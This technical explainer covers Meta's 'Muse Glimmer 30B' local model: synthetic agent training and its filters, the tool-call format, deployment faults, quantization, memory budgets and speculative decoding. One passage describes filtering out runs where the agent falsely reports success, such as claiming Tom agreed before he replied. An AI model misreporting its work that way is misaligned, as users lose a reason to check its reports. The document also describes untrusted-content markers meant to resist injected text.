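| The agent works out the cause and repeats the call correctly | Yes |
| It deletes the old entry, writes to Tom and reports the new time | Yes |

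The result passes all three checks, so the run can become a training example. Meta's published sample, the weather request from the first section, includes such a record. It passed both of its checks and has a reward of 1.

### Three filters

Meta first drops whole runs that fail basic standards, including those that don't reach the goal, duplicate other runs, or contain incoherent text or "fourth-wall" breaks, where something gives away that the world is artificial.

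Within successful runs, the second filter excludes bad tool calls, bad searches of saved notes and other undesirable behaviour from the loss, but leaves them in the text.

Finally, a judging step compares the agent's statements with what happened. It removes runs with invented facts, false claims of success or results that nobody confirmed. If the agent tells the physiotherapist that Tom has agreed to the new time before Tom replies, the run is removed even though the calendar is correct. This filter matters for an assistant because a user who gets a false report of success has no reason to check.

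The first filter may drop runs in which the agent rightly stops and reports that it can't do the job. If the checking rules count these runs as failures, the student gets few examples of this behavior. Meta does not say whether it included impossible tasks. It also doesn't give the number of universes or the share of runs that each filter removed, so it is hard to judge how strict the filters are.

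### How this could teach recovery

The second filter changes the cross-entropy loss by giving each token a weight:

loss = −Σ_k w_k ln s(y_k | y_1, …, y_(k−1))

Here y_k is the k-th token of the session, and s is the probability the student assigns to it given all earlier tokens. The weight w_k is 1 for tokens the student should learn to write and 0 for the rest.

In the example, the call with "Friday 3pm" has a weight of 0, so training does not make that call more likely. But the call and its error message stay in the context when the student learns to predict the corrected call, so the student learns what to write after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

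Training on the whole run would be worse because the student would also learn to write the bad call. It would also be worse to cut the call and the error out of the text, since the student would then see only sessions in which everything worked, the same problem as in the multiplication example in the previous section.

Meta presents this exclusion as quality control and does not say it was meant to teach recovery. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning should also help, because both train the student on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

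It is less clear how many kinds of error the student encountered. Most of the errors in these sessions probably came from the agent's own bad calls. Meta does not describe deliberately breaking the imitation applications, for example with expired logins, timeouts or half-finished operations, although the real web must have caused some failures. Meta warns that the model may make mistakes in multi-step reasoning, particularly in new situations that its training data did not cover well.

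### The claim about failure recovery

Recovery would be very valuable in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps is roughly

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

With p at 98%, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 82% | 37% |
| Four in five | 92% | 67% |

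Meta says on the model card that when a tool call fails or returns something unexpected, Muse Glimmer "diagnoses the error and retries rather than halt". Neither the card nor the technical report measures how often it does this. Many of Meta's agent tests require some recovery. For example, a programming agent has to respond when its code fails a test, and GAIA2 changes the situation mid-task. But the scores combine recovery with other skills, and a model can score well by making few mistakes.

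A direct and fairly simple test of failure recovery would be to take tasks the model usually solves, make one tool call fail at a fixed point, and compare the success rate with that of undisturbed runs. Anyone could run this test, since the weights are open. Until someone does, it is plausible, but has not been demonstrated, that the training made the model good at recovering from failures.

Recovery can fail even when a model retries. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a user's post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that the rival Gemma 4 writes malformed tool calls in long sessions and then gets stuck repeating them. The user trained an add-on that reduced the problem but overfitted to the synthetic training data. Training on Meta's much larger set of synthetic sessions carries a similar risk.

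Retrying can also do harm. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, retrying means paying twice. Meta recommends that developers add safeguards, such as asking a person to confirm any action that can't be undone.

### How messages reach the right place

Each message that Muse Glimmer writes begins with a header that names its recipient, which can be the model itself, a tool or the user. The system prompt ends with a list of valid recipients. Each function of a tool has its own entry, so the functions for viewing and editing a file are separate recipients.

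The model writes tool calls in ATEM, Meta's XML-based Agent Tool Calling Format. In the corrected calendar call, the header names the calendar function. Below it, an outer pair of tags encloses the block of calls, an inner pair names the function again, and further tags hold the title, date and time. The model writes text and numbers as they are and uses JSON, a common data format, only for lists and structured values. This is convenient for programming because in JSON the model would have to put a backslash before every quotation mark in a piece of code and encode every line break, and one slip could make the whole call unreadable.

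The model first writes to itself that the date was in the wrong format, and ends this message with an end-of-message marker. It then writes the new call to the calendar function. The harness runs the call and adds the confirmation to the text, below a security notice and between two markers that label it as untrusted outside content. Both markers carry the same identifier, which should make it harder for text inside a result to imitate the closing one. Finally, the model writes to the user that the meeting is now at 15:00 on Friday, and ends the reply with an end-of-turn marker.

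Meta varied the format of tool results during training. Some were in XML or code blocks, some were between brackets, arrows or other symbols, and some came after the word "Observation". This helps because harnesses format results differently, and a model trained on only one format might misread others, for instance by mistaking a result for part of the user's request.

### What breaks in practice

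The unusual format causes problems when the software around the model handles it incorrectly. Meta's model card describes several such faults. vLLM's guide to the model, also titled *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes others, as does Atomic Chat, which publishes its own compressed builds.

| What the user sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only one of several tool calls runs | The software stops at the end-of-message marker |
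| The answer begins with the header of a message to the model itself | The llama.cpp version is too old to separate the messages |
| Reasoning and answer run together | vLLM is running without the model's own reasoning parser |
| Tool calls do not work in llama.cpp | The option that applies the chat template (`--jinja`) is missing |
| The answer is empty and there is no error | The model reached its context or token limit while thinking |

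The first fault occurs when the software treats the end of a message as the end of a turn. An agent can make several tool calls in one turn, such as requests for the calendar and Tom's latest email, and the harness can run them in parallel. If the software stops generation at the first end-of-message marker, it cuts off the rest of the turn, including any further calls. In the layout that vLLM documents, the reasoning ends with the same marker, so the software might not even receive the first call. Meta advises stopping only at the end-of-turn and end-of-text markers.

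A server also has to pass tool calls in a form the harness can recognize. NVIDIA's *Tool-Calling Reliability for Local Inference* explains that OpenClaw can't run a tool if the call arrives as ordinary text in the reply. The user just sees code on the screen. This can affect any local model, but the risk is greater with a new format that older software doesn't support.

Empty answers are harder to diagnose. One cause, covered in the first section, is that llama.cpp divides its context among simultaneous requests. The startup log shows how much each request gets. A limit on reply length can also cause empty answers, and vLLM then returns the empty reply with the code for a normal stop. Atomic Chat warns that at the default reasoning strength, the model can use up all its tokens on thinking, even for a short answer.

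Hugging Face's sample configuration for OpenClaw leaves little room for this, with a context of 32,768 tokens and a maximum of 8,192 per reply. The full-precision model's responses in Meta's compression tests averaged about 11,000 tokens. Those tests include hard problems, and most steps of an agent's work need much less thinking, but a difficult step could easily exceed the reply limit.

*Darkmux Genesis II*, a user's account of an earlier local model, describes such a fault. Long OpenClaw runs ended without an error, but the last response broke off in the middle and the final report never came. The user spent four sessions changing the prompt before finding the cause in the configuration of the software that ran the model.

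Faults may also be hard to reproduce. When vLLM's testers sent Muse Glimmer the same request several times, with random sampling turned off and a fixed seed, the replies were 70, 80 and 86 tokens long. A failed tool call may therefore work the next time with no change to the setup.

### Reports from users

Meta names two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, but the evidence is better for OpenClaw. Meta's published training example comes from an OpenClaw dataset, and Meta ran the agent tests GAIA2 and WildClawBench in OpenClaw. It doesn't mention Hermes Agent in any of its benchmark descriptions.

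There are few independent accounts of the model. Willison tried it on release day in his own coding agent, after patching the plugin that connected the two. He pointed the agent at the source code of Datasette, his database tool, and asked "how does auth work?" The model explored the code through a long series of tool calls and then produced an answer. This shows that Muse Glimmer can keep using tools in a harness that Meta probably did not train it for, but the task only involved reading files, and Willison did not grade the answer.

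Hugging Face, which helped to launch the model, published more ambitious demonstrations. In one, Muse Glimmer inspects the computer, finds or makes a compressed version of itself, starts a server with it and checks that the server works. The prompt lists the eight steps and includes an instruction to claim completion only after the checks succeed, so the demonstration is better evidence that the model can follow a procedure than that it can plan one. Unsloth, which distributes compressed builds, reports that a version with about two bits per weight made more than 100 tool calls. That count does not show how many of the calls were correct or useful.

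OpenClaw is more cautious than Meta in its advice on local models. It warns that a single 24 GB graphics card can handle only lighter prompts, and slowly, and it recommends the largest version of a model that the user can run. This advice is older than Muse Glimmer, whose small KV cache should make long prompts easier to fit. OpenClaw's later *v2026.9.2* release added a guided setup that chooses a local model configuration to suit the computer and checks that the model can use tools. This check should catch a server that returns tool calls as plain text, but a short test is unlikely to reveal a context limit that matters only hours into a session.

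## Compressing the weights to fit 24 or 32 GB

Muse Glimmer's text model takes up 55.7 GB at full precision. Meta wanted it below 20 GB so that a 24 or 32 GB machine would also have room for the image encoder, the drafter and the KV cache. Meta kept every weight but stored each one less precisely, a method called quantization. It did this after training, so the network could not adapt to the rounding as Gemma 4's did.

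### Sixteen levels and a shared scale

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. To make good use of those 16, the software divides each matrix into small groups of neighbouring weights, often 32, and gives each group its own levels. In the simplest version, the levels are evenly spaced between the group's smallest weight m and its largest weight M. The spacing, or scale, is

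s = (M − m) / 15

The software replaces each weight w with a whole number q from 0 to 15. When the model runs, the program turns q back into an approximate weight ŵ:

q = round((w − m) / s), ŵ = m + s × q

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, so that the scale is 0.05. Six of them could look like this:

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
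| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 |

Weights of 0.03 and 0.07 now have the same value, but no weight is off by more than half the scale, or 0.025. A fifth bit would allow 32 levels and roughly halve the errors, and a sixth would halve them again.

One unusually large weight makes the whole group less precise. If the largest weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45, the scale would be 0.20 and the errors would be four times as large. Smaller groups limit this effect, but each group needs its own stored scale and minimum. In llama.cpp's 4-bit format, Q4_K, these take 16 bits for each group of 32 weights, so a "4-bit" weight takes up 4.5 bits.

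### Where extra bits help most

The network multiplies each weight in a matrix by one of the matrix's inputs, so a rounding error does more harm where that input is usually large. Atomic Chat measured these inputs over 5.6 million tokens and found that, on average, the ten strongest of the 6,656 inputs to a layer's attention accounted for 38.8% of the total squared size. A quantizer can use these measurements to choose scales that keep errors small for the weights that multiply the largest inputs.

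Whole matrices differ too. Atomic Chat took a build with roughly three bits per weight, stored one part of it more precisely, and measured how much closer its next-token probabilities came to those of the full-precision model. The table gives the reduction in KL divergence, the measure from pre-training, for each gigabyte added:

| Part stored more precisely | Size added | Ordinary text | Agent sessions |
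|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.11 GB | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| W_down | 0.32 GB | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| W_gate and W_up | 0.65 GB | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| Queries, attention output and gate | 0.22 GB | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Input table | 0.35 GB | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Output matrix | 0.18 GB | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |

On ordinary text, extra precision for the key and value weights helps a lot for the memory it takes, because Muse Glimmer has so few of them. On agent sessions, extra precision helps much more in the feed-forward network and the input table. The best choice also depends on the size of the build. At about 8 bits per weight, Atomic Chat got its largest improvement from the input table.

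### The fixed scheme and the searched one

Meta's 17 GB build follows Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp scheme that stores most matrices at 4 bits per weight. The scheme uses more bits for the output matrix and, in some layers, for the value matrices and W_down. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that Meta stored the output matrix at 5 bits instead of 6 and used groups of 128 weights for the higher-precision parts, where llama.cpp uses 16 or 32. Larger groups need fewer scales, and they avoid a problem with groups of 16 in MLX, Apple's library for running models on Macs. Meta found that both changes had a negligible effect on quality.

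For the dynamic build, Meta used a search to choose the precision of each part of the text model. It divided the model into 418 units: eight matrices in each of the 52 layers, plus the input table and the output matrix. Each unit could be stored at 4-, 5- or 6-bit precision. That allows 3^418 combinations, a 200-digit number and far too many to test them all.

Meta chose how many bits to give each part of the model using EvoPress, an evolutionary search method that Sieberling and colleagues published in 2025. The search varies an allocation by giving some parts more bits and others fewer, while keeping the total size within a limit. It measures how far the compressed model's output probabilities are from the full-precision model's under each variant, keeps the best and repeats the process.

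The winning allocation used 4 bits for 51 units, 5 bits for 130 and 6 bits for 237. If all the units were the same size, the average would be nearly 6 bits per weight, including the scales. The real average is lower, so the search must have given the larger matrices fewer bits. It assigned 4 bits to the input table and 5 to the output matrix, which fits Atomic Chat's finding that extra bits do little for the output matrix.

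The average for a whole build follows from its size and the text model's 27.85 billion weights:

- **17 GB build:** 8 × 16.8 / 27.85 = 4.8 bits per weight
- **Dynamic build:** 8 × 19.65 / 27.85 = 5.6 bits per weight

Meta describes the compression as "approximately 4-bit", which is loose for the 17 GB build and misleading for the dynamic build, in which more than half of the units have 6 bits. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the text model would take only 13.9 GB.

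### Accuracy on 15 benchmarks

Meta compared several compressed versions with the full-precision model on 15 benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 75.7 | 11,070 |
| Dynamic build | 75.6 | 11,417 |
| Greedy search | 75.3 | 10,754 |
| 17 GB build | 74.8 | 10,774 |
| NVFP4/MXFP8 | 74.4 | 10,988 |

The greedy search, a simpler alternative to EvoPress, starts with 6 bits everywhere and lowers the precision of the units where this saves the most memory for the least change in the model's probabilities. NVFP4 and MXFP8 are 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, whose levels are closer together near zero. *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang server program, lists a mixture of the two at about 19.5 GB. If Meta tested the same mixture, it was nearly 3 GB larger than the 17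 GB build and no more accurate.

Meta's model card lists the loss as 0.2% for the dynamic build and 1.0% for the 17 GB build. The differences in the table are 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. Rounding can explain the mismatch if the card's figures are also percentage points. They can't be relative losses calculated from the same scores, because the 17 GB build's loss would then be at least 1.1%.

The dynamic build's loss is too small to distinguish from chance. Meta does not give the number of questions, but if each test had 500 and the model answered each question once, the average over 15 tests would have a standard error of about half a point. The 17 GB build's loss is more likely to be real. Meta also measured how well each version predicted ordinary text and code, and this ranked the versions in roughly the same order as accuracy did.

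Compression can also slow a reasoning model down by making its reasoning longer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* cites two papers for this effect at low bit widths: *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2026). Meta's builds use more bits and show no clear sign of it. The dynamic build's responses were 3% longer than the full-precision model's, and the 17 GB build's were 3% shorter.

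### What the average can hide

The 17 GB build lost an average of 0.9 points over 15 tests. It could have lost about a point on every test, or 13.5 points on one and nothing on the others. Meta does not publish the individual scores or name the tests. It says on the model card that compression causes "minimum to no degradation on agentic tasks", but gives no figure for agentic tasks alone.

That gap matters because compression may affect agent work differently from other text. Atomic Chat measured its own builds on both, and two of them are close in size to Meta's:

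| Atomic Chat build | KL divergence, ordinary text | KL divergence, agent sessions | Different top token, agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 GB | 0.019 | 0.092 | 4.6% |
| 19.1 GB | 0.009 | 0.065 | 3.6% |

The divergence is five to seven times as large on agent sessions as on ordinary text. According to Atomic Chat, agent text is much more predictable, so the model usually gives one token a very high probability, and even small shifts in its probabilities add a lot to the divergence. The most likely token changed slightly less often than on ordinary text, so the higher divergence does not mean that these builds make more mistakes as agents. Still, a test on ordinary text is a poor guide to agent work, and Meta used ordinary text and code to choose which builds to test further.

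At 3.6%, the most likely token would differ at about 400 positions in an 11,000-token response. Most of these differences are probably harmless, such as a choice between two equally good words, but a wrong character in a file name can make a tool call fail.

Small losses in accuracy also add up over an agent's many steps. As a hypothetical example, if accuracy per step fell from 99.5% to 99.3%, the chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake would fall from 61% to 50%. Such a drop would be hard to see in a test with short answers. Meta warns of "minor quality differences in edge cases".

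Meta does not say whether it ran its published scorecard at full precision, but it probably did, since it reports compression as a loss relative to the full-precision version. If so, someone using the 17 GB build should expect scores about a point lower on average, enough to erase some of Muse Glimmer's narrow leads. Its rivals also need compression to fit on the same machines, but Meta has not published a comparison of all three in compressed form, which would be the fair test for local use.

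### The full memory budget

The totals below include Meta's compressed image encoder and drafter, and an uncompressed KV cache, which takes 1.8 GB for one 131,072-token session or 7.3 GB for four.

| Running total | 17 GB build | Dynamic build |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 16.8 GB | 19.7 GB |
| With image encoder | 18.2 GB | 21.1 GB |
| With image encoder and drafter | 19.8 GB | 22.7 GB |
| The same, plus one full session | 21.6 GB | 24.5 GB |
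| The same, plus four full sessions | 27.1 GB | 30.0 GB |

The software also needs working memory, probably about 1 GB. Atomic Chat's measurements on an RTX 5090 suggest this figure, assuming they are in binary gigabytes, which are slightly larger than decimal ones, as they appear to be. A card sold as 24 GB holds 25.8 GB in the decimal units used for file sizes, but working memory and the computer's display can use up most of the extra 1.8 GB.

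The 17 GB build therefore fits on a 24 GB card with all its parts and one full session, but the dynamic build does not. The dynamic build could run there without the drafter, for a total of 22.9 GB, or with all its parts and a session of 32,768 tokens, for 23.2 GB, though both would be very tight. On a 32 GB card, the dynamic build has plenty of room for one full session and just enough for four.

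These totals assume Meta's compressed encoder and drafter. The uncompressed versions that Atomic Chat offers are 3.9 and 5.1 GB, which is 6 GB more in total, and with them the 17 GB build no longer fits on a 24 GB card. Atomic Chat measured 24.6 GB in use with its own 16.0 GB build, both uncompressed parts and a context of only 16,384 tokens.

The label "4-bit" is also a poor guide to size. LMSYS lists an 18 GB NVFP4 version that fits on an RTX 5090 together with the uncompressed drafter. The NVFP4 version in vLLM's guide takes up 25.4 GB because its image encoder, input table and output matrix are uncompressed. It ran on the same card at full context, using 28.8 of 32.6 GB, but ran out of memory when vLLM's testers added the drafter.

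### Which machines can run it

The technology site Notebookcheck names NVIDIA's RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 as suitable cards. The 3090 and 4090 have 24 GB of memory, and the 5090 has 32 GB. AMD recommends its Radeon AI PRO R9700, which also has 32 GB, and PCs with its Ryzen AI Max+ processors, whose graphics unit shares the PC's main memory.

On a Mac, only part of the shared memory is free for the model. ApX, which offers a memory calculator for language models, counts 18 of 24 GB as usable on a Mac. Applying the same three quarters to larger Macs gives these estimates:

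| Machine | Memory for the model | Largest practical setup |
|---|---|---|
| Mac with 24 GB | about 18 GB | None of Meta's builds |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 24 GB | 17 GB build, all parts, one full session |
| Mac with 32 GB | about 24 GB | 17 GB build, all parts, one full session |
| Graphics card with 32 GB | 32 GB | Dynamic build, all parts, up to four full sessions |
| Mac with 48 GB | about 36 GB | Dynamic build, all parts, four full sessions |
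| Mac with 128 GB | about 96 GB | Full precision |

ApX underestimates the memory needed when it lists a 24 GB Mac as sufficient. Its total of 16.9 GB for a short session includes only 14 GB for the weights, as if each took exactly 4 bits. With ApX's other allowances unchanged, Meta's actual 16.8 GB file raises the total to 19.7 GB, which is too much for that Mac.

LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, lists a minimum of 26 GB of memory. Its more exact figure is 25.77 GB, which is 24 GB in binary units, so LM Studio may have converted Meta's 24 GB target. If so, the figure does not include memory for a Mac's other programs, and a 24 GB Mac may not be enough.

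Unsloth recommends a 32 GB Mac for its 4-bit build and a 48 GB Mac for its 6-bit build, which agrees with the estimates above. RadixArk recommends at least 48 GB for *Muse Glimmer q4 MLX*, its text-only 4-bit version for Macs. In *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026), PyTorch's developers describe running a coding agent on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. There is little public evidence from Macs with less memory.

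On a machine that can hold either build, the dynamic one averages about 0.8 points higher in accuracy but runs more slowly. On an Apple M5 Pro without the drafter, LMSYS measured 12.6 tokens per second for the dynamic build and 15.3 for the 17 GB build.

Neither of Meta's builds fits on a 16 GB card, but smaller builds by others do. Atomic Chat's 12.2 GB version has about 3.5 bits per weight and leaves room for the image encoder. On agent sessions, its most likely token differs from the full-precision model's at 7.1% of positions, about twice the rate of the 19.1 GB build. The rate rises to 12.1% for a 9.3 GB build. Nobody has published agent benchmark scores for these smaller builds, so users have to test how often such differences make a task fail.

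## Generating text faster with a drafter model

Compression also makes the model faster, because the chip has less to read from memory for each token. Meta speeds it up further with a drafter, a small second model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

### Why reading the weights limits the speed

Writing one token takes about 56 billion arithmetic operations, roughly two for each weight in the text model. An RTX 5090 can do more than 100 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would take less than a millisecond. But the card also has to read 16.8 GB of weights, which takes 9.4 milliseconds at 1,792 GB per second.

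Dividing a machine's memory bandwidth by the size of the 17 GB build gives a ceiling on its speed without a drafter. Meta's measurements are all somewhat below it:

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured without drafter | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 107 | 74.9 | 70% |
| MacBook with M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 37 | 26.6 | 73% |
| MacBook with M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 33 | 23.7 | 73% |

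These three machines differ greatly in computing power but reach nearly the same share of their ceilings, which is good evidence that memory is the main limit.

The Mac bandwidths are inferred, because Apple sells each chip in two versions and Meta does not say which it used. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)*, a user's conversion of the model with detailed speed tests, lists Meta's Mac file at 17.9 GB. To read that file once per token at 23.7 tokens per second, an M4 Max would need 424 GB/s, more than the slower version's 410 GB/s. The same calculation gives 476 GB/s for the M5 Max, more than the 460 GB/s that Apple's *MacBook Pro (16-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)* lists for the slower version. Meta therefore almost certainly used the faster version of both chips.

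The ceiling limits how many passes through the network can run per second, so a method that produces several tokens per pass can exceed it. Another user's compressed version, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, has a ceiling of about 97 tokens per second without a drafter and reached 136.5 with one.

### Speculative decoding, step by step

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the method that Meta uses. Each round has four steps:

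1. The drafter proposes the next k tokens.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position. It reads its weights only once for this.
3. The software goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts or rejects each one.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the main model's probabilities.

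A round therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1.

The rule for accepting a token depends on how the software chooses tokens. In greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, it accepts a proposal only if the main model would have chosen the same one. With random sampling, it compares the drafter's probability for the proposed token, q, with the main model's probability, p:

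chance of accepting = min(1, p/q)

If the software accepts each token with the same probability α, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per round is

N = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α at 80%, a draft of 5 tokens gives an average of 3.7 tokens per round, and a draft of 15 gives 4.9. Longer drafts add little because everything after the first mistake is discarded.

The speed-up also depends on the time each round takes:

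speed-up = N × T / (T_draft + T_check)

T is the time for an ordinary pass of the main model, T_draft is the time to write the draft, and T_check the time to check it. If checking takes no longer than an ordinary pass and drafting takes a tenth as long, generating 4.9 tokens per round makes the model 4.4 times as fast.

### Why the drafter does not change the answers

The sampling rule preserves the main model's probabilities exactly. Take the Australian capital example from pre-training again, with the teacher's probabilities now belonging to the main model and the student's to the drafter:

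| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (p) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Drafter (q) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The drafter proposes Sydney twice as often as it should, so the software rejects half of those proposals. It draws each replacement, in proportion to p − q, from the tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely, and here the only such token is Canberra.

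The same result holds for any probabilities. The drafter proposes a token with probability q, and the software accepts it with probability min(1, p/q), so the chance of both is the smaller of p and q. Where p is larger, replacements for rejected tokens add the remaining p − q. The total is always p, the main model's own probability for that token, so a bad drafter slows generation but doesn't reduce the quality of the text.

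Small rounding differences can remain. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) describes its version of the method as preserving the distribution "within hardware numerics". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, after which the text may differ. This should not make the answers worse on average.

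### How DFlash proposes 15 tokens at once

Earlier drafters usually wrote one token at a time, so drafting time grew in proportion to the draft's length. Meta's drafter uses the design from *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026), which works on a block of tokens at once. The block has 16 positions. The first holds the latest confirmed token, and the drafter fills in the 15 blank ones in a single pass.

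A small network could not guess that far ahead from the text alone, so DFlash also gives it the main model's internal numbers, which contain some information about what is likely to come next. In Muse Glimmer, these come from layers 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49 of the 52. The software combines them into one list per token and supplies it to the attention part of each of the drafter's five layers. The main model has already computed these numbers, so using them takes little extra computation. When Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer drafter without them, the speed-up was only about two to three times.

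Giving the drafter five layers was a compromise between tokens per round and drafting time. In tests on competition mathematics, using eight layers instead raised the average from 5.99 to 6.33 tokens per round, but the larger drafter took longer to run, so the speed-up fell slightly, from 4.71 to 4.64 times.

Filling all the blanks at once can produce words that don't fit together. *Muse Glimmer 30B* explains that the software draws each token in the draft independently. If the text could continue with either "for example" or "such as", the draft might contain "for as", and the main model would probably reject the second word.

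Meta trained the drafter on Muse Glimmer's own answers, since those are what it has to predict. The training loss, from *D-PACE* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to the positions in the block that currently limit how much of a draft the main model accepts. As the drafter improves at the early positions, the loss shifts weight to later ones.

### Meta's results

With the drafter, Meta measured these speeds for the 17 GB build:

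| Machine | Software | Without drafter | With drafter | Speed-up given by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | llama.cpp | 74.9 | 233.4 | 3.1 |
| M5 Max | ExecuTorch | 26.6 | 50.2 | 1.8 |
| M4 Max | ExecuTorch | 23.7 | 37.8 | 1.5 |

Meta seems to have rounded the speed-ups down, because the ratios of the speeds are 1.9 for the M5 Max and 1.6 for the M4 Max. Meta averaged the figures over what it calls a diverse set of prompts, which it has not published. The model handled one request at a time and used greedy decoding.

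Macs probably gain less because they have less computing power to spare. Checking 16 tokens requires reading the weights only once but doing 16 times the arithmetic. In the user's tests on an M4 Max, checking up to 3 tokens took no longer than an ordinary pass, 4 to 8 tokens took about 1.5 times as long, and 9 or more took 2.3 times as long. If a round produces 4.4 tokens and drafting adds a tenth of a pass to the 2.3 for checking, the speed-up is 4.4 / 2.4, or about 1.8, which is close to Meta's results. The 2024 survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* also found that most such methods gain more on high-performance graphics cards.

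A shorter block might therefore be faster on a Mac. By the same estimate, a block of 8 tokens would produce about 3.9 tokens per round instead of 4.4, but each round would take only about as long as 1.6 passes, for a speed-up of 2.5. According to PyTorch, ExecuTorch lets users choose the block length, but Meta does not say which length it used on the Macs.

The software may also account for part of the gap. LMSYS tested the same 17 GB build on the same RTX 5090 card with SGLang, and the drafter raised the speed by a factor of only 1.9, from 72.6 to 140.7 tokens per second. With an NVFP4 version of the model, the drafter raised it from 63.9 to 236.4.

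### Speed at the recommended settings

Meta recommends sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which means drawing tokens according to the model's unmodified probabilities. However, Meta ran its speed test with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Drafts are usually less successful with sampling, because the main model sometimes picks a less likely token. On two Qwen3 models, Chen and colleagues found an average speed-up of 4.9 times with greedy decoding and 4.1 times at a temperature of 1.0.

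z-lab's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-DFlash2* reports a test of Meta's drafter at all the recommended sampling settings and high reasoning strength, on an H200 data-centre card:

| Test | Tokens per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| MT-Bench (chat) | 3.5 | 2.6 |

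The drafter still speeds up generation when the model uses sampling. But an H200 has far more computing power than a home PC, so the table does not show how close an RTX 5090 would come to 233.4 tokens per second.

This test was mainly meant to promote DFlash 2, a successor that Inco AI made by training Meta's drafter further. DFlash 2 keeps several candidates for each position and selects a sequence that fits together, which addresses the "for as" problem. It produced 4.4 to 6.6 tokens per round and made the model 3.1 to 4.6 times as fast as it was without a drafter.

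The advantage shrinks when the model handles many requests at once, because the chip then has less spare computing power. With 32 simultaneous requests on the H200, Meta's drafter made generation at most 1.4 times as fast, and it made chat slightly slower. LMSYS measured a 1.4-fold speed-up for the 17 GB build with eight simultaneous requests on the RTX 5090. An agent that runs several subtasks in parallel will therefore benefit less than Meta's figures suggest.

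### What others have measured

Outside tests broadly confirm the speeds without a drafter. The user with the M4 Max ran Meta's Mac build and got about 24 tokens per second on the best prompts. MLX and Apple's Core AI were faster on that machine, running similar 4-bit versions at about 27 tokens per second.

Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* reports that the model generated 11.7 tokens per second for a single request on the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer. Qwen3.6-27B generated 12.4 and Gemma 4 31B generated 6.8. On the same kind of machine, LMSYS measured 12.1 tokens per second for Muse Glimmer without the drafter and 36.4 with it.

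Notebookcheck reports AMD's preliminary figures of up to 53 tokens per second on a Radeon AI PRO R9700 and up to 24 on a PC with a Ryzen AI Max+ 395. AMD must have used a drafter, because without one the memory of these machines would limit them to about 38 and 15 tokens per second.

PyTorch reports that the model generates 21.6 tokens per second on an M5 Pro without the drafter and 33.0 with it. The first figure looks too high. Apple lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 307 GB per second, which limits the 17 GB build to about 18 tokens per second without the drafter. PyTorch may have used a faster chip or a smaller file.

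Agents on a Mac can also generate text faster without a second model. The M4 Max user's software looked for earlier text that matched the latest tokens and proposed the tokens that had followed it. This raised the speed from 27 tokens per second to 50 for tool calls, which repeat a lot of text from the prompt, and to 37 for ordinary chat. This method needs no extra weights in memory, but it works poorly when the model writes something new.

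### From tokens per second to waiting time

The user waits for the reasoning as well as the answer. The table applies Meta's speeds to three answer lengths from earlier sections. The two shorter lengths are the averages for multilingual test questions at low and high reasoning strength, and the longest is the 17 GB build's average over 15 benchmarks.

| Answer | RTX 5090 | M5 Max | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
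| 557 tokens, with drafter | 2 s | 11 s | 15 s |
| 2,453 tokens, with drafter | 11 s | 49 s | 1 min 5 s |
| 10,774 tokens, with drafter | 46 s | 3 min 35 s | 4 min 45 s |
| 10,774 tokens, without drafter | 2 min 24 s | 6 min 45 s | 7 min 35 s |

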